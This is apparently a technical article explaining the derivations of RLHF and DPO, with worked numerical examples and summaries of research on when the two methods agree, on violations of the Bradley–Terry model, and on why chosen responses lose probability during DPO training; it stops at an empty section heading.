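# Gaps between the derivations of preference optimization algorithms and their observed behavior

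## What do the derivations of RLHF and DPO promise?

Preference optimization is the part of a language model's training that uses comparisons between responses, rather than examples to copy, to change how the model answers. People, or other AI models standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind of response they marked. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its standard three-stage recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. A simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), followed in 2023. Each method has a short derivation that shows what a perfectly trained model would look like. Models trained in practice often look different, and researchers have explained only some of the differences.

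### Language models as probability distributions

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of about −10.5. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower probability, regardless of quality. In reinforcement learning, the distribution $\pi$ is called the *policy*. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so a policy can make one response more likely only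 by making others less likely.

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses by raising their log-probability. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy moves from it during later training. Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt, a *chosen* response $y_w$ and a *rejected* response $y_l$.

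The source of those responses matters. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training, and off-policy data come from another model or an earlier version. Lambert notes that practitioners of preference tuning use "on-policy" loosely, and often include responses from the checkpoint at which tuning began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes a procedure that samples both responses from the reference model. The paper's dialogue experiment could not follow this procedure because it used 170,000 existing dialogues from Anthropic, with responses from a language model that the researchers could not identify, so they had to build a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

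### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF first turns comparisons into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

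Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 0.731, and a lead of two raises it to 0.881. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a *reward model* $r_\phi$ to estimate them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is

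$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. Minimizing this loss means finding the scores under which the judges' recorded choices would have been most probable.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

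for each prompt. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model, and the number $\beta$ sets its weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in that penalty is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. The common name for this version is *reverse KL*; *forward KL* averages over the reference model's responses instead (some papers swap the names). Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can judge accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

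The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

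Now put this expression for the reward back into $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. The result is older than RLHF, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the same step in reinforcement learning methods going back to 2010. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives $\pi^*$ by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. In that paper's reading, RLHF keeps the original model and tilts it, multiplying each response's probability by a factor exponential in its reward.

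A small example makes this concrete. Suppose only three responses are possible, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 1.733$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. This policy has an average reward of 0.742 and a KL of 0.192, so its objective value is 0.550, which equals $\log Z$, as the identity requires. The reference model scores 0.300. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1, but its KL penalty is 0.693, so it scores only 0.307.

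The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, response A gets more than 99.99% of the probability, while at $\beta = 10$ the optimal probabilities are about 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175, close to the starting probabilities. The reward and $\beta$ affect the optimum only through their ratio. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying both by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

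### Searching for the optimum with reinforcement learning

The formula is hard to apply directly to a real model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which most early RLHF work used, samples responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model, minus the KL penalty. It compares the results with the predictions of a second network, the value model. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. PPO takes a few such steps on each batch of samples, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction.

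Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, omits the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the result as its training signal. The standard version also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward.

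Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the source of the reward and can use either optimizer. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. RLVR needs no preference pairs or Bradley–Terry model, but the formula for the optimal policy still applies because it holds for any reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

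### The DPO shortcut

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum can be solved for the reward. This expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta$ times a log-ratio, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the table, the log-ratios 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550 are the rewards 1, 0 and −1 with 0.550 subtracted from each, so the differences between them are the same as those between the rewards. The two sets of probabilities are therefore enough to recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

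That constant contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Substituting the expression into the model makes the constant cancel:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

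The last step replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward*, and it takes the place of the reward model's score in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

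DPO is thus ordinary reward-model training with scores computed from the policy itself. It uses no sampling during training and no separate reward model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward has an equivalent in the DPO form, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they then imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the DPO form.

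The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, the weight on each pair's gradient is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The weight grows for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and shrinks for pairs that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

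### Five expectations, and which of them follow

Readers of the derivations are likely to expect that DPO reaches the RLHF optimum, that chosen responses become more probable, that the trained policy ranks pairs correctly, that a better reward model yields a better policy, and that the KL term keeps the policy close to the reference model. The derivations support these expectations to very different degrees.

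The claim about the shared optimum has the best support. *FestDPO* (2026), an application of DPO, repeats it, stating that under Bradley–Terry, the DPO objective and KL-regularized reward maximization have the same optimal policy. This holds for exact optima if judges choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the comparisons cover the possible responses, and the policy can represent any distribution (the proof assumes a "general non-parametric policy class"). The derivation doesn't establish what happens when these conditions fail, or describe how the policy changes during training. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out that the policy and implicit reward match at each fixed setting of the parameters, but the implicit reward changes with every update, so DPO training does not maximize one fixed reward.

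The first DPO experiments hinted that sharing an optimum is a weak guarantee. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted average reward against KL for 22 training runs across methods and settings. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. No policy can beat the exact optimum for the true reward at a given KL, so PPO must have stopped short of it. They reasonably presented the result as evidence of DPO's efficiency, but it is equally evidence that proving where an objective has its maximum does not establish where an algorithm will stop.

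The DPO loss contains only a difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. A natural reading of the gradient suggests otherwise, and the original paper encourages that reading by saying that the gradient "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions". If the probability of a chosen response falls from 0.3 to 0.03 while that of the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.002, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss on that pair drops from 0.693 to 0.095, although both responses have become rare. Lambert warns that DPO drives up only the margin, so both probabilities can fall. A chosen response can lose probability even with perfect training. In the table, a judge would prefer B to C 73% of the time, so B is usually the chosen response of that pair, yet its optimal probability is 0.173, down from 0.3. A response gains probability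 at the optimum only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, and being better than one particular rival does not ensure that.

For the ranking of pairs it helps to keep two measures apart. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least the probability of the rejected one. *Reward accuracy* is the share in which the reward, explicit or implicit, is higher for the chosen response. DPO's loss works on the second. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived what perfect optimization would do to the first. If a fraction $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y_w$, then

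$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula for the ideal policy includes the reference model's probabilities, so the reference model's ranking can persist. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, 70% of judges prefer the chosen one, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal policy's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is then (0.2/0.5) × (0.7/0.3), or about 0.93, so it still favors the rejected response, although its implicit reward orders the pair correctly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO paper, the ideal policy would favor the chosen response by nearly two thousand to one. The ideal policy therefore ranks the pair correctly when the judges' preference is strong enough, relative to $\beta$,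 to outweigh the reference model. Chen and colleagues also include an easier case as a sanity check. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the policy being trained ranks it correctly too.

The formula implies that a reward that is exactly right, up to a constant for each prompt, gives exactly the right policy, but not that a reward model with higher accuracy on test pairs gives a better policy. Rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 rank the three responses in the table the same way as 1, 0 and −1, but with $\beta = 1$ they lead to probabilities of 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175 rather than 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward differences, and the optimal policy depends on it exponentially. An isolated error can therefore change the policy greatly. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a single response by one point multiplies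 its weight in the optimal policy by about 22,000, and the error won't show up in a test set without that kind of response.

The KL term guarantees a bound on the policy's distance from the reference model at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, though a looser one than the word "constraint" suggests. The optimal policy scores at least as well on this objective as the reference model, so its KL is at most its gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. In the example, the gain is 0.442 and the KL is 0.192. Because the bound grows with the gain, the optimal policy will move far from the reference model if there is enough reward there to outweigh the penalty.

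DPO's loss has no KL term. The reference model enters only through the log-ratios of responses in the data, and nothing in the loss directly limits how the probabilities of other responses change. When judges are truly unanimous ($\alpha = 1$), the formula from Chen and colleagues makes the optimal ratio infinite at any $\beta$, so the reference model does not constrain the policy even on the pairs in the data. PPO and GRPO include a KL penalty, but they must estimate it from samples, and the choice of estimator introduces its own complications. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models have removed the penalty.

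## Under what conditions are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

For DPO and RLHF to be equivalent, judges must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy must be unrestricted, the reward model must be able to represent any reward, and the data must record how often judges preferred each response, not just one verdict per pair. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Researchers have tested the effects of limited models and one-verdict labels on trained language models, most of them small. The harm from preferences that violate Bradley–Terry has so far been shown only in proofs.

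### A policy that can represent the optimum

A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does under this limit. Every policy within the model's reach has an implicit reward. Given unlimited data from Bradley–Terry judges, DPO selects the reachable reward $r$ that minimizes

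$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y'),\; p_r(y \succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare the two responses, $p^*$ is the true chance that a judge prefers $y$, and $p_r$ is the chance that $r$ implies. Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the surface of reachable rewards. If the true reward lies on that surface, DPO finds it, and with it the RLHF optimum. If not, no reachable reward fits every pair, and the result depends on which pairs are most common in the data.

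Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst. Judges prefer the second-best 73% of the time, and the policy can fit this only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the outcomes are:

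| Training | $\theta$ | Best | Second-best | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only second-best against worst | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO reverses the order of the top two responses and leaves the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. The reference model covers every response, which *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues DPO needs, so coverage alone is not enough. RLHF with an accurate reward can never end below the reference model's average reward, whatever the policy class, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, which incurs no penalty.

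The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that some changes to the reward make no difference to RLHF because the policy cannot act on them. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and second-best responses is such a change when the policy is close to the reference model, since $\theta$ only trades one for the other. AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra free number $\delta$ and minimizes

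$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) + \lambda \,\big\| \mathrm{avg}\big(\delta\, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \big\|^2$$

The penalty keeps the extra variables close to reward changes that do not affect the RLHF solution, so they absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In the example, AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.5$ regardless of which pairs dominate the data. This is in the right direction but only halfway to the RLHF optimum, because the derivation is exact only in the limit of large $\beta$.

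Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, then measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap.

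These gains don't establish that a limited policy class was the cause, since a free number for every response could also absorb noisy labels. In a more direct test on two smaller models, the researchers trained only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside it, and report that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO. Neither experiment measures how far the true reward lies from the rewards a real language model can express.

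### Which of the two models is weaker

RLHF is also limited, because a reward model can represent only some rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) compares RLHF and DPO under every combination of strong and weak models. The comparison assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and scores each final policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward.

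| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

In both "at least as good" cells, the better method does strictly better on at least one constructed problem. When only the policy is weak, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy within reach, while DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different policy. When only the reward model is weak, RLHF optimizes a distorted reward, which DPO avoids by not training a separate reward model. When the policy and reward model are both weak but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO tie again. Online DPO, which collects comparisons on fresh samples from the policy during training, can beat both methods in that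 tied case. But it can't always make up for a weak policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective approximate RLHF's.

It is not obvious which case applies to a real system. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, which suggests that the reward model was the weaker of the two. However, Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's when both are the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas an optimal policy must also account, at each token, for the rewards of all the ways the reference model might continue.

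The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues study a two-token model in which responses have $d$ features and the true reward depends on only $k$ of them. They prove that a reward model can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$ from $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference model and is no longer sparse. However, the faster rate requires a search over small subsets of features, which is generally impractical. The practical estimator they analyze has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes for which they prove DPO's lower bound.

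They then tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened, but lost when only the reward model was. RLHF also lost when both were weakened, which they attribute to the poor reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

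Their evidence from larger models comes from other groups' results, one of which does not fit their explanation well. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat the version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward.

### A reference model that is not too wrong

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a condition on the reference model. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for the optimum, this means that for every pair

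$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This is the requirement that already followed from the formula of Chen and colleagues: the judges' preference must outweigh the reference model's.

Equivalence fails when a pair violates the condition. The proof starts from the RLHF optimum, multiplies the probability of the pair's chosen response by $e^{\epsilon}$ and that of the rejected one by $e^{-\epsilon}$, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. If $\Delta r$ is the true reward difference, the DPO loss on the pair falls from $-\log \sigma(\Delta r)$ to $-\log \sigma(\Delta r + 2\beta\epsilon)$. A nearby policy therefore has a lower loss, so the RLHF optimum does not minimize the DPO loss.

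The earlier example narrowly violates the condition. With reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, 70% of judges favoring the chosen response, and $\beta = 1$, the left side is −0.916 and the right side is −0.847. Setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the loss from 0.357 to 0.301.

The proof's arithmetic is right, but it never uses the violated condition. The same step lowers the loss on any pair, including one that the reference model already ranks correctly, because the proof counts only verdicts for the chosen response. If the data also contain the 30% of verdicts that favor the other response, as Bradley–Terry implies, the step raises the expected loss from 0.611 to 0.615, and the RLHF optimum is still the minimum. The proof assumes verdicts in both directions when it establishes equivalence, but only verdicts for the chosen response when it refutes it. With verdicts in both directions and an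 unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF share an optimum whether or not the condition holds, while with verdicts only for the chosen response, they don't share one even when it does.

The condition identifies the pairs that the shared optimum ranks wrongly. Yang and colleagues found violations in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. These were mostly pairs on which the reference model favors the rejected response, because the average reward correction on the condition's right-hand side was only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. At this $\beta$, a correction of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that judges prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. That preference is implausibly weak, which suggests that the reward scores were not on the Bradley–Terry scale.

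Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses, weighted by $\gamma$. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

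They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimum rank every training pair correctly. Taken literally, though, the margin at the reported setting of $\gamma = 0.25$ is about 18,800 for two 100-token responses in which each token has probability 0.9. With a margin that large, the loss would push on every pair at full strength throughout training. The implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, in which case the theorem does not describe the loss that produced the results.

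On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons after CPO and 28.9% after DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark that corrects for length, it won 26.6% after CPO and 25.1% after DPO. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. With a newer model as judge, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%.

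DPO thus depends heavily on a good starting model, as the formula for its optimum suggests. It is less clear whether CPO works by repairing violated pairs. A control experiment removed the reference model's wrong rankings directly, by replacing negative log-ratios with zero before running DPO. This version of DPO scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's advantage probably comes from something else in the margin.

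### More than one verdict per pair

Labels are usually one-sided because a typical dataset records a single verdict for each pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified the consequence for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, a single verdict for $y_w$ makes the judges look unanimous, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite reward difference. DPO's optimal ratio is then infinite at any $\beta$, as it would be if the judges really were unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that when no response appears in more than one pair, the log-ratio gap is infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any positive $\beta$.

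$\beta$ controls how far the policy moves for a given reduction in loss. To reduce the loss on a pair to 0.01, the log-ratio gap must reach 4.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 46 at $\beta = 0.1$, and at either setting a larger gap would lower the loss further. A separate reward model trained on the same labels also has no finite optimum, but its training stops at finite scores, which RLHF then balances against the KL penalty. In DPO, only the end of training or parameters shared between pairs limit how far the policy moves.

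Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's loss has its minimum at a finite gap, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, and penalizes overshooting. IPO is derived by maximizing the probability of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. It still controls only the gap. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, both responses can drift far from their reference probabilities as long as their ratio stays fixed.

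According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original demonstration that DPO overfits in this way used a synthetic problem with no language model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) adds evidence from language models trained on arithmetic puzzles with 86,000 preference pairs. DPO needed a larger $\beta$ to remain stable and avoid overfitting, while IPO's accuracy varied little with $\beta$. Experiments cannot produce an infinite gap, which exists only in the limit, but the weak protection a small $\beta$ gives against overfitting is visible in trained models.

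Removing the infinite optimum does not reliably produce a better model. In the MMLU-Pro test by Gopalan and colleagues, IPO trained on chat data scored higher than DPO (31.7% to 27.1%). In the AlpacaEval 2 comparison by Yang and colleagues, IPO scored lower (20.4% to 25.1%).

### Preferences that scores can express

Bradley–Terry gives each response one score and models the log-odds that judges prefer A to B as A's score minus B's. It can therefore describe only preferences for which the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because the scores cancel. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from the model by squaring this sum and averaging over random triples of responses. This average, called the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when some set of scores fits the preferences.

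A cycle is the plainest violation. Suppose that judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each log-odds is 0.847, and the sum is 2.542 instead of zero. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the score differences that DPO fits to the three pairs. If the data contain each pair equally often, the expected loss is the average of $f(d_1)$, $f(d_2)$ and $f(d_3)$, where

$$f(d) = -0.7 \log \sigma(d) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-d), \qquad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$$

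The three differences average to zero and $f$ is strictly convex, so the average of $f$ over them is at least $f(0)$, with equality only when all three are zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the scores are equal, which makes DPO's optimal policy the reference model, even though judges had a clear preference on every pair. The loss at this optimum is $f(0) = \log 2$, or 0.693, whereas a predictor that could fit each pair separately would predict 70% every time and reach 0.611.

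A reward model fitted to the same comparisons also gives A, B and C equal scores, so the KL penalty keeps the RLHF policy at the reference model. DPO and RLHF remain equivalent here, but neither reflects the judges' preferences. With unequal sampling, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. If the dataset omits the comparison of C with A, the fitted scores imply that judges prefer A to C 84.5% of the time, when they actually prefer C 70% of the time. Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 84.5% of the time.

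A larger network does not remove this excess loss. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the best possible loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a term that shrinks as the network grows. They also prove a lower bound on the excess, proportional to the triangle-curl, which holds if preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from zero and one. For the 70% cycle, with both responses in each pair drawn at random from the three, the lower bound is about 0.022, the upper bound is about 0.060, and the actual excess is 0.055. This excess is smaller than the 0.082 above because a third of such draws compare a response with itself. The paper contains no experiments, and its assumptions exclude the one-sided labels for which DPO has no finite optimum.

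Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Consistent judges can't produce a symmetric cycle with majorities larger than two thirds, so the 70% example also needs some inconsistent judges. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a cycle in majority preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that judges draw their rankings independently at random, and real judges probably agree more than that.

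Language models often stand in for human judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the cycles earlier work found in these models' preferences come from a mixture of several internally consistent orderings within one model. It is unknown how much such cycles harm DPO in practice. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot reveal them, because a cycle involves at least three responses.

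## Why does the probability of the preferred response fall during DPO?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Widening that gap changes parts of the model that also affect other responses, and some of those responses can gain so much probability that the chosen response's probability falls. This mechanism is well understood for one-token responses, and the theory is rougher for longer ones, though it still yields a good predictor of which preference pairs cause this fall.

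### What the loss leaves free

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The same definition applies to a single pair.

The DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall, because the loss improves whenever the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. IPO and several other preference losses share this property. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added an SFT term, which rewards raising the preferred response's probability, and found the decline largely suppressed, though it did not test the same setup without the term.

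Displacement also occurs on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the typical log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected test responses dropped sharply after DPO.

Some papers use "displacement" more loosely, for any fall in the chosen response's probability during training. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, tracked the implicit rewards under DPO. The chosen reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that the response is more likely than under the reference model, so the chosen response's probability fell from a peak but stayed above its starting point. Some explanations of displacement fit one kind of fall better than the other.

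### The early explanations

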